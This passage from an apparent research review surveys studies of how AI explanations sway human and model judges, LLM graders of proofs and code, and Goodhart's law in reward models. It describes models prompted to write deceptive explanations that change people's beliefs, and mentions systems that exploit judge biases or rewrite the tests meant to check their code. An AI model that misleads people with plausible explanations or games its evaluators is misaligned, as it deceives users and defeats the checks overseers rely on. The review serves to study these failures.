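| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 56.2% | 58.3% |
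| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 59.1% | 60.4% |

The columns don't fit together exactly, because the tables in the paper differ from one another by a point or two.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read a reasoning trace accepted 15 points more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about the same share of the wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who read arguments on both sides. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this conclusion for traces, and the quoted description fits one-sided arguments only slightly better.

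The study is also too small to rank the kinds of explanation. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements. If these were independent, the standard error of the difference in discrimination between two groups would be about 10 points. Discrimination was 15 points higher with either the trace or the two-sided arguments than with no explanation, a difference of one and a half standard errors that could easily be chance. People accepted 58% of wrong answers with one-sided arguments and 47% with two-sided arguments, a gap that is also about one and a half standard errors. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made eight judgements and half of all judgements concerned the same four problems.

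Despite this uncertainty, readers of traces and of two-sided arguments told right answers from wrong ones better than chance, by about three standard errors. The clearest differences between groups are that people who read a trace or a one-sided argument accepted right answers more often, by just over two standard errors each. Even in the best groups, a reader's acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was right. It multiplied the odds by about 1.4, which raises a 50% chance to 58 or 59%.

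Arguments for and against an answer changed people's judgements differently from the traces. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who read both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and their overall acceptance rate stayed at 57%. Some of the objections they read didn't identify an actual mistake. For an integral that R1 had solved correctly, V3's case against the answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without finding any in the solution. Such objections can make a reader doubt right answers as well as wrong ones.

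The value of that caution depends on how often the system is wrong. In the experiment, where half the answers were wrong, readers of traces and readers of both sides were equally accurate. If 90% of the answers were right and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, readers of traces would judge 72% of the answers correctly and readers of both sides 66%. Readers of both sides would still accept fewer wrong answers, which might matter more in medicine than in homework. Debate, in which models argue against each other, is a more elaborate way of showing people both sides.

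### Rating the explanation instead of the answer

People's ratings of an explanation track correctness less well than their decisions to accept an answer. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's reasoning helped them understand how it had reached its answer. Participants called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the reasoning trace only 56.5% of the time, although V3 wrote the argument without access to R1's reasoning and so could not have reported it.

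Calculations from the published breakdown show that people called a trace helpful for about 62% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. For the one-sided argument, the figures were 84% and 82%, so its helpfulness rating barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People accepted the answer more often when they found a trace helpful (87%) than when they didn't (36%), but they judged fewer answers correctly (56% versus 67%).

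A larger experiment found even less connection between how people rated an explanation and whether the answer was right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a prepared response from a fictional AI system called Theta, then gave their own answer. The responses varied in whether the answer was right, whether they included an explanation and whether they included links to sources, and each person saw all eight combinations. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer.

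| Shown with the answer | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers | Justification rating, right answers | Justification rating, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

When responses had no sources, people thought the explanations justified wrong answers just as well as right ones. Averaged over responses with and without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers by about 9 points and agreement with wrong answers by about 7. The description "persuasive but not informative" fits this result better than it fits the results of the study where the phrase was first used.

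In the first two rows, people agreed with more wrong answers than right ones because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answer therefore usually seemed more plausible from the start, so the difference between rows is more informative than the level of any one row.

Kim and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. Their results show that a model can defend a wrong answer to a lay reader as convincingly as a right one, but not that a model's own mistakes always come with explanations as good as those for its correct answers. A model that goes wrong while solving a problem may leave signs of confusion in its work. They report that the explanations resembled what ChatGPT wrote when asked only the question, but for questions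 it normally gets right, that comparison covers only the explanations for right answers.

The helpfulness ratings for the exam problems fit this distinction. Traces that R1 wrote while solving a problem got somewhat better ratings when the answer was right, while arguments that V3 wrote to defend a given answer got nearly the same ratings whether the answer was right or wrong. The numbers are too small to be conclusive, but the pattern makes sense, because the correctness of an answer has less influence on an explanation when the model receives the answer before writing.

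Explanations also made people more confident and less curious. Without sources, average confidence rose from 4.55 to 5.26 on a 7-point scale when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71% to 28% when it was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study by Steyvers and others, which also found that people overestimate language models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations.

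### Explanations written to deceive

If a model can argue for either side, someone can tell it to argue for the false one. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this with 589 people in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Each person rated 20 true or false statements on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", saw an AI system's verdict on each, and could then change the rating. Some participants rated news headlines and others rated trivia. Some saw only the verdicts, while others also saw explanations. Everyone received a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback.

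Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did, and more than wrong verdicts without explanations. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the work, reports the same pattern in 1,192 people. The two samples may overlap, so it may not be an independent replication.

Part of the gap between deceptive and honest explanations may come from what people believed beforehand. Someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can't move much further towards that view after an honest explanation, but a deceptive one can move them a long way in the other direction. This doesn't affect the comparison between deceptive explanations and wrong verdicts given without an explanation, because both push the reader the same way. That comparison is therefore better evidence that the explanation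 itself persuades people.

A deceptive explanation need not contain any obviously false statement. Danry and colleagues imagine an AI system that defends the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. It mentions lyophilisation and chromatography, which manufacturers really do use to make vaccines, but falsely suggests that these processes produce large emissions. A reader who looks up the two terms will find that they are real, and so may trust the rest of the explanation.

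### Access to the evidence

Showing people the source helps them judge answers, but it does not make them reliable. In an early experiment, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (*QED*, 2020) had 354 people judge a system's answers to questions from Google's search engine. Every rater saw the passage the system had taken its answer from. One group saw only the answer highlighted, a second also saw the sentence containing it highlighted, and a third saw further highlights linking words in the question to words in the passage. For a question about the number of seats in the University of Michigan's stadium, these highlights would link the stadium's name to the word "Its" in "Its official capacity is 107,601."

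The researchers made these highlights by hand to imitate a system that reasons in this way. If such a system answered wrongly because it confused two things, the highlights would show which words it had wrongly linked. Raters accepted between 90% and 92% of the right answers in all three groups. They accepted about 55% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 53% with the sentence highlighted, and 50% with the links highlighted as well. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers therefore rose from about 35 percentage points with no explanation to 40 with both kinds of highlight.

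The gain from the links is small but probably real, since it held up when Lamm and colleagues allowed for differences between raters and between questions. The same analysis suggests that the links also made people slightly less willing to accept right answers, so some of the gain came from greater caution. Raters marked about 71% of the answers as correct, even with the passage in front of them and a warning that the system was wrong about half the time.

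The sources in the experiment with Theta helped more. Without explanations, they raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. But adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68% to 77%, which removed most of the benefit. The conditions also favoured the links, because Kim and colleagues checked that all the linked pages were real and relevant and found that they tended to be accurate, which isn't always true of the sources that AI systems provide.

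Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time and Theta's wrong answer the other 63%. People who had sources but didn't click gave the right answer 24% of the time. Since people chose whether to click, those who did may just have been more careful.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open two evidence documents in the same window, without following a link. They named the evidence as their most useful source of information whether the system was right or wrong, but they used it less when they also had a written explanation. They turned back to it when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. These findings don't by themselves show that the evidence improved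 decisions.

In an early trial of the same experiment, participants could take as long as they liked to decide whether each claim was true. They often read the evidence and ignored the AI system's explanation. Warren and colleagues then added a five-minute limit and changed the question so that people would have to consider the system's output.

### Errors that readers can see

Wrong answers are easier to catch when the explanation contradicts itself. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. On the question about Brazil, Theta's answer was yes, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

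The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, so part of this difference may come from the questions themselves. Danry and colleagues found something similar with a wider range of statements. Readers found explanations less credible when the reasons didn't support the verdict, and deceptive explanations with this flaw misled them less. Readers can spot this kind of flaw from the text alone, but they need outside knowledge to spot a false premise in a logically valid argument.

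None of Theta's twelve explanations for right answers contradicted itself, but three of the twelve for wrong answers did. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to reject an answer, but finding none multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 12/9, or about 1.3. People often missed or disregarded contradictions, since they still agreed with most of the answers that contained one.

### Expertise and time

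The errors a reader can see depend on their expertise. Before showing participants each AI answer, Palod and colleagues asked whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem.

| Shown with the answer | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
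| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

The figures are the share of AI answers that people judged correctly. People who said they knew the solution did best with no explanation, while the others did no better than guessing without one. An expert can compare the AI's answer with their own, so an explanation adds less and might even distract them. The table can't show whether explanations distracted people, because few participants knew any given solution and they assessed their own knowledge. But the left-hand column suggests that knowing the subject helps more than reading any of the explanations.

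A habit of thinking carefully may be a poor substitute for knowing the subject. Danry and colleagues measured cognitive reflection, the tendency to question an answer that comes to mind quickly, and found that it didn't necessarily protect people from deceptive explanations. Readers may think hard about an argument and still be unable to tell that one of its premises is false.

Time probably matters too, though these experiments didn't compare groups given different amounts of it. Kim and colleagues cite earlier psychological research in which superficial features of an explanation influenced people more when they were short of time and knowledge. In their own experiment, people who opened a source spent an average of 2.1 minutes on the question, about twice as long as those who didn't. The participants with the exam problems had even less opportunity to check. The researchers expected them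 to finish in about 20 minutes, or two and a half minutes per problem, including reading the explanation and filling in the ratings.

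## How well language models' ratings separate right answers from wrong ones

Unlike those participants, who may have run short of time, a language model can rate thousands of solutions, but it may still lack the knowledge to check them. A reference-free judge receives a question and a proposed solution and returns a verdict or a score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that output a number directly from models that write a critique first and take the rating from it. One set of instructions in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) tells the judge to work out at least part of a solution, compare the proposed answer with it, reject anything that contains an error, and end with a yes or a no.

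A language model can tell right answers from wrong ones much more easily when it can see the correct answer. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a GPT-5 judge with the answer key agreed with fixed marking rules on 99.31% of about 70,000 answers to exam questions. It only had to recognise the same number written in different ways. A judge without the key has to go by the solution's steps or general appearance, or solve the problem itself and compare the results.

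Checking the steps can work even when the judge doesn't know the answer. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) gave models 500 grade-school mathematics problems, each with a confident but wrong hint, and had an auditor check only whether the steps in each response supported its conclusion. Llama 3.3 70B got 96.2% of the problems right without hints, 90.2% with them, and 96.6% after revising its responses in light of the audit. Some of that recovery may have come from having a second attempt. The test also favored the auditor, because models often derived the right answer but then gave the hinted one, leaving a visible contradiction.

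The results also depended on the judge's ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to resist unjustified criticism when GPT-4o judged its responses, but GPT-5.2, judging the same responses, found that it often gave in.

### When the judge has to solve the problem

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, work out what would follow if a judge could only solve and compare. In their model, the judge finds its own answer and accepts the proposed one if the two match. Let c be the probability that the judge's answer is right, and k the number of possible answers. The judge accepts a right answer whenever its own is right, so its true-positive rate is c. It accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong answers, its false-positive rate is (1 − c)/(k − 1), and so

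discrimination = c − (1 − c)/(k − 1) = (ck − 1)/(k − 1).

The AUC is one half plus half the discrimination. A judge that can solve 70% of four-option questions accepts 70% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. A judge that can solve only 40% accepts 40% and 20%, respectively, and one that guesses accepts 25% of each.

Real judges may do worse than this, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If the judge that solves 70% of the questions repeats the learner's mistake whenever it goes wrong, it accepts 30% of the wrong answers instead of 10%. Chen, Wei and colleagues therefore treat the formula as an upper limit. Doing better than guessing is necessary but not sufficient for a judge to be useful.

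They then recorded judges' scores on answers whose correctness they could check. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones usefully on factual questions and graduate-level science, but did no better than chance on research mathematics. Liu and colleagues find a similar link in their survey. Language models that act as reward models by writing critiques tend to judge better if they reason better, especially in mathematics and code. The survey also reports that many reward models get worse when the subject, the difficulty or the format of the solutions changes.

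Differences in question difficulty can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a learner gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. A judge that accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, without reading any answers. It would be useless for best-of-n selection, where all the candidates answer the same question. Chen, Wei and colleagues avoid this problem by only comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Most published figures for judges pool all the questions, so they may be too high.

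A judge's benchmark score also tends to overstate c. Some scores leave out questions that the model never finished answering, and the model may have seen other questions in training. Solving a question also differs from grading someone else's solution. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that all three factors made the benchmark score overstate the competence that matters for judging.

Not every judge behaves like a solver. The 4-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers to GSM8K accepted 65% of the wrong ones. Those problems have many possible answers, so two independent mistakes would rarely match. The model was therefore either repeating its own mistakes or accepting solutions because they looked sound. The solver model can also underestimate a judge's accuracy, since a judge that can check the units or test one step of a proof may catch errors in problems it couldn't solve. Chen,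 Wei and colleagues therefore limit the solver model to questions with a single answer and no marking scheme.

### Grading proofs

Many proof problems have no final answer to compare, so the grader has to find the step that fails and decide how much it matters. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should each reduce the mark by a certain amount. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

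The study measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. A disagreement of two marks counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.76, and their grades were within one mark on 85% of the solutions. None of the 14 models reached a kappa of 0.70 with the experts, even when given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without either, the best model reached 0.53.

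The reference material raised kappa by only 0.06 on average. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without it, because they often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up instead.

Ospanov and colleagues improved the grades with a method called MABGrader. The model first writes a justification for each of the eight possible grades. It then repeatedly rates how fair the justifications are, most often choosing those that have scored well so far or that it has seldom rated. The table compares this method with taking the most common grade from 16 ordinary attempts. All the figures are for models given the reference solution and marking scheme.

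| Model | Kappa, ordinary grading | Average error in marks | Kappa, MABGrader | Average error in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

With ordinary grading, three of the four models gave flawed proofs 1.4 to 2.2 marks too many on average. These solutions are probably a hard test for a grader that relies on appearance, because each began as a correct proof and still reads much like one. With only 48 solutions, small differences between models mean little, and newer models may do better. MABGrader can't replace a reference-free judge because it needs the reference solution and the marking scheme.

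Much higher figures for automatic graders are often based on averages. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports on an automatic grader that marked 840 proofs by 14 models. Each model's average grade correlated with its average from human experts at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Averaging partly cancels errors on individual proofs, and a grader that gave every proof two marks too many could still have a correlation of 1. The paper recommends human checks on individual grades. When Ospanov and colleagues tried the same grading instructions with their four models, kappa on individual proofs was at most 0.55. The models and the measure differ, but agreement on individual proofs is more relevant to a developer who needs to know whether a particular proof is right.

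Models can grade too generously or too harshly. In *RefGrader* (2025), models that graded competition proofs in a single pass gave too many marks to weak and partly correct proofs and were more accurate on strong ones. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), the model was harsher than the human graders. Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of 87% of solutions, while the model agreed with the graduates on 67%. It often found a real mistake but rated it as more serious than the human graders did, or it deducted marks for omitting steps that the course allowed students to skip. On one late part of a problem that built on earlier parts, the model agreed with the graduates only 33% of the time, while the two groups of assistants agreed 93% of the time.

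Experts also disagree, and more about the reasoning than about the result. In a check of human grading for *IMProofBench* (2025), a collection of research-level problems, pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct but only 66.7% on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. They gave the same overall grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, in 56.2% of cases. These graders knew the problems less well than the specialists who normally grade them, so the specialists may agree more often. Experts seem more certain when they only have to judge whether a proof is correct. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), they flagged fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain.

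Models may judge answers better when the work is divided among several judges. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single judge assessing the answer and all the reasoning together agreed poorly with human labels. The researchers replaced it with one judge for the final answer and four for different kinds of faulty step. The new judges reached an F1 score, which combines precision with the true-positive rate, of 0.93. That score may overstate their performance, because the researchers measured it on the same 80 development examples they used while building the system.

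### What a plausible explanation does to a judge

None of these studies isolates the influence of the explanation, because a different solution usually brings a different answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the answer fixed and changed only the accompanying text. They had 14 multimodal judges, which could read both images and text, rate answers to 180 questions about charts, medical images and other pictures. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote the answers, of which 84 were right and 96 wrong.

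Judges saw each answer alone and with several kinds of text. These included the reasoning trace that GPT-5.4 mini wrote with the answer, a plain justification it wrote afterwards, and persuasive rewrites using 41 techniques, such as compliments and threats. For a chart of national incomes, a plain justification might identify the lowest line at the right-hand edge, then give the country just above it as the answer. The controls were generic text with nothing specific to the question and a reasoning trace from a different question.

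| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% | 19 points |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | 17 points |
| Reasoning trace | 88.3% | 71.4% | 17 points |
| Persuasive rewrite | 87.4% | 70.1% | 17 points |
| Generic text | 74.9% | 54.5% | 20 points |
| Trace for another question | 46.0% | 25.5% | 21 points |

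On average, the 14 judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation. A plain justification lowered that rate by 12.7 percentage points, and a reasoning trace lowered it by 13.8. But the share of right answers they accepted also rose by 11 or 12 points, so the explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer and hardly changed how well they told right from wrong. The readers who judged Theta's answers responded in much the same way.

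Cai and colleagues confirm this with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates a rater's ability to tell two things apart from its readiness to say yes. It measures ability as d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate), where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Explanations raised the average d′ by 0.04 to 0.09, too little to distinguish from no change. They also made raters readier to accept answers, and this effect was several times larger and clearly not due to chance.

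Plain justifications left discrimination almost constant but made the judges accept more answers. About 47% of all answers were right, but the judges accepted about 66% without explanations and 78% with plain justifications, so the gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy grew from roughly 20 points to 32. A developer who relies on the pass rate might conclude that a system had improved when it had only started to explain its answers. However, a rejection became better evidence that an answer was wrong. It divided the odds that the answer was right by 1.8 without an explanation and by 2.4 with a plain justification.

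When the judges saw an explanation, the rate at which they rejected wrong answers fell by about 20 points for the eight open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models. It rose for the other two, by 2 to 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 6 to 11 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The proprietary models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so explanations might sway them less at higher settings. But when Cai and colleagues asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers.

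Judges can also be misled on questions they can answer correctly. In a second test, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini invent wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The judges got 93% of these questions right when they answered them directly. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when shown no explanation and 77% when shown a persuasive one. They rejected far fewer wrong answers to the harder questions, so being able to answer a question helped, but they still accepted some wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. Cai and colleagues also tried telling judges to answer first, which helped some of them.

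The controls suggest that judges respond to what an explanation claims. Generic text made them slightly stricter, and a trace for another question made them reject most answers, including more than half of the right ones. Their ratings evidently reflected whether the text supported the answer, but often not whether it matched the image.

### Rhetoric, confidence and polish

Cai and colleagues had three models rate how much each explanation relied on rhetoric, meaning anything other than describing the evidence that pushes the reader towards the answer. Across the 41 techniques, the rank correlation between these ratings and the fall in rejections of wrong answers was 0.00, and it was within 0.04 of zero for each rater separately. Threats, which the raters found the most rhetorical, lowered rejections by 15.2 points, and a style that packs in information, which they found the least rhetorical,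 lowered them by 14.4.

Rhetoric may still matter. The average ratings for the techniques ranged only from about 1.8 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, because the rewrites had to keep the original evidence. All the techniques had fairly similar effects, and the judges disagreed about which worked best, which would hide a weak relation. But a plain justification did as much damage as the average persuasive rewrite, so a filter for manipulative language would miss much of the problem.

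Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, had earlier shown that explanations can make wrong answers look right to both people and models. They told models to argue for the second-best answer to commonsense questions. For example, when asked what the government sometimes has too much of, GPT-3.5 argued for "trouble" instead of "control". People rated how convincing each answer was from 1 to 5, before and after reading the argument.

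The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4's arguments but only by about 0.1 or less for those of Claude and GPT-3.5. Two of the three judge models also rated the wrong answers as more convincing afterwards. The third, Mixtral, hardly changed, but it gave every answer the same score on some tasks, so its ratings are not very informative. The study didn't test arguments for right answers, so it can't show whether the judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or simply rated all answers higher. The later experiment with images was able to distinguish between the two.

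Ajwani and colleagues also counted persuasion strategies. Between 38% and 78% of the arguments expressed exaggerated confidence, depending on the model and the task, but the instructions had told the models to present the wrong answer as definitely correct. Counting a strategy also doesn't show that it persuades, and the rhetoric ratings in the image experiment give some reason to doubt that it does.

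Other features of the text are harder to rule out. Cai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges favoured longer answers, or gave higher scores to answers containing phrases unrelated to their content. Their own experiment doesn't test length, because they asked for explanations of 80 to 100 words. It does show that empty text doesn't always make wrong answers more convincing, since judges rejected wrong answers more often, by 3 points, when given generic text.

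A language model judging code can overlook serious faults when the code looks polished. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 in a commercial setting. One program kept reserving memory without releasing it and would eventually have crashed under heavy use. The judge gave its robustness a 4 and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it a 1. Another program silently discarded every error, and the judge praised this as defensive. It had identified the relevant lines but misjudged what they would do. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

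### Agreement on a small sample

Developers often try to correct a judge's mistakes by rewriting its instructions until its scores match human ones. Wahi did this with 15 directories of code that senior engineers had scored, and the judge eventually matched the engineers' scores exactly on 80% of them. With the same instructions, it matched them on only 51.9% of the full set of 54 directories.

The judge matched 25 of the 54 directories with its original instructions and 28 after the last of the five revisions that Wahi reports for the full set. The 54 include the original 15. If the judge still matched 12 of those, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. New definitions and scoring rules brought no improvement. The one clear gain, from 23 matches to 28, came from making the judge write its reasons before its score, though a difference of five directories in a single run could partly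 be luck.

The drop from 80% is most likely due to overfitting, where instructions suit the examples used to tune them but not new ones. The labels may also explain some of it, because the engineers scored only the 15. A model that Wahi had adjusted to agree with them scored the other 39, and its errors would make the judge look worse. The scores also measure code quality, not whether an answer is right. Still, a judge tuned on a few labelled answers can look far more reliable than it is, even before any model is trained to get high ratings from it. The only way to detect this is to test the judge on labelled answers that were not used in the tuning.

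## How proxy objectives are gamed

When Wahi tuned a judge's instructions on a small sample, agreement on that sample turned out to be a misleading proxy for agreement in general. Gao and colleagues treat this kind of overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, which covers all proxies. When a developer trains a learner to earn high ratings for its explanations, the rating is a proxy for the goal of a right answer.

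### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Neither version explains the collapse, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

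*Regressional* failures come from noise. If a proxy is the true value plus some error, the options with the highest scores tend to have errors in their favor as well as high true values. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The team would do better than if it drafted at random, but many of its players would be worse than their height suggests.

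*Extremal* failures happen when a proxy tracks the goal within the ordinary range but not beyond it. A wind gauge may be accurate in normal weather but read too low in a hurricane, so its readings stop predicting damage when the damage is worst. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example in language models. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the reward model may learn to prefer length itself, and a language model trained to score well on it can then write answers far longer than any in those data.

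*Causal* failures happen when the proxy is correlated with the goal but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. Students who have learned more get higher marks, but a teacher who changes a student's marks does not increase what the student has learned.

*Adversarial* failures require another agent with different aims. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

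Best-of-n selection only chooses among answers the learner already gives, so its main dangers are noise and extreme cases. Training changes the learner itself, so causal failures are also possible, and a capable learner might deliberately work against the rater. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do that. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes newer systems that exploit a judge's biases or rewrite the tests meant to check their code.

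### Picking the best of n by a noisy rating

The loss from noisy ratings is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the quality of a learner's answers to a prompt averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. A rater's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same standard deviation, and both are normally distributed. The ratings then correlate with quality at 0.71. The developer collects n answers and keeps the one with the highest rating.

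The ratings have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's average rating is 50 + 1.77 × 14.1 = 75. A formula that Gao and colleagues prove gives the quality to expect from an answer with a given rating:

expected quality = average quality + (rating − average rating) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

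Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Here the fraction is 100/200, so only half of the winner's 25-point lead is real, and its quality averages 62.5.

| Number of answers | Winner's average rating | Winner's average quality | Average quality if chosen by quality itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 16 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 67.7 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 | 75.1 |
| 1,000 | 95.8 | 72.9 | 82.4 |

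The gap between rating and quality grows from 12.5 points at n = 16 to 22.9 at n = 1,000, but quality keeps rising. Choosing by rating always gives 71% of the improvement that choosing by quality would give, the same as the correlation.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that this form of Goodhart's law is the easiest to beat, since Bayes's rule can correct for the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable. Both are partly right in this example. A developer who knows the two variances can predict quality accurately by halving each rating's distance from 50, but the same answer still ranks highest, so the developer would still choose it.

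### When large errors are common

Quality keeps rising in the table because very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows, so extreme errors are much more common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy-tailed errors can cancel the entire benefit of selection. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than it does, the average true value of the accepted outputs eventually returns to its level without selection as the developer raises the bar for acceptance.

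Suppose 20% of answers are right. A rater gives each right answer 1 point and each wrong answer 0, plus a random error, and the developer accepts only answers that score above a threshold. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, 64% of the accepted answers are right at a threshold of 2, 91% at a threshold of 4, and more than 99.9% at a threshold of 10. If instead the error exceeds any value t above 1 with probability 1/t², the shares at the same thresholds are 50%, 31% and 24%, and they keep falling towards 20% as the threshold rises.

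To score above 10, a right answer needs an error above 9 and a wrong answer needs one above 10. With normal errors, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so nearly all the answers that score above 10 are right. With heavy-tailed errors, the probabilities are 1/81 and 1/100, so a right answer is only about 1.2 times as likely as a wrong one to score above 10.

A KL penalty may not prevent a learner from raising its ratings without becoming more accurate. If rating errors are heavy-tailed, about one output in a trillion might score above a million. A learner that produces such outputs once in 10,000 times raises its average rating by at least 100, but the KL divergence is only about 0.002 nats. The other 9,999 outputs are the same as before, so accuracy hardly changes.

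Kwa and colleagues point out that a reward with an upper limit prevents this kind of failure. The share of favourable votes from a judge is one such reward, because it can't exceed 1. But squeezing unlimited scores into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect which answer best-of-n selects or which answers are above a given threshold.

Heavy tails may also be uncommon in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined tens of thousands of scores from two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on strings of random tokens. They also searched for strings that the larger model would score too highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too,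 but don't prove it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines which applies. If errors are added to the true value and are independent of it, selection can be useless but not harmful, because a better output always has at least as good a chance of passing. Selection can do worse than a random choice only if the errors depend on the outputs, for instance by favouring a certain kind of wrong answer.

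### Hackable proxies

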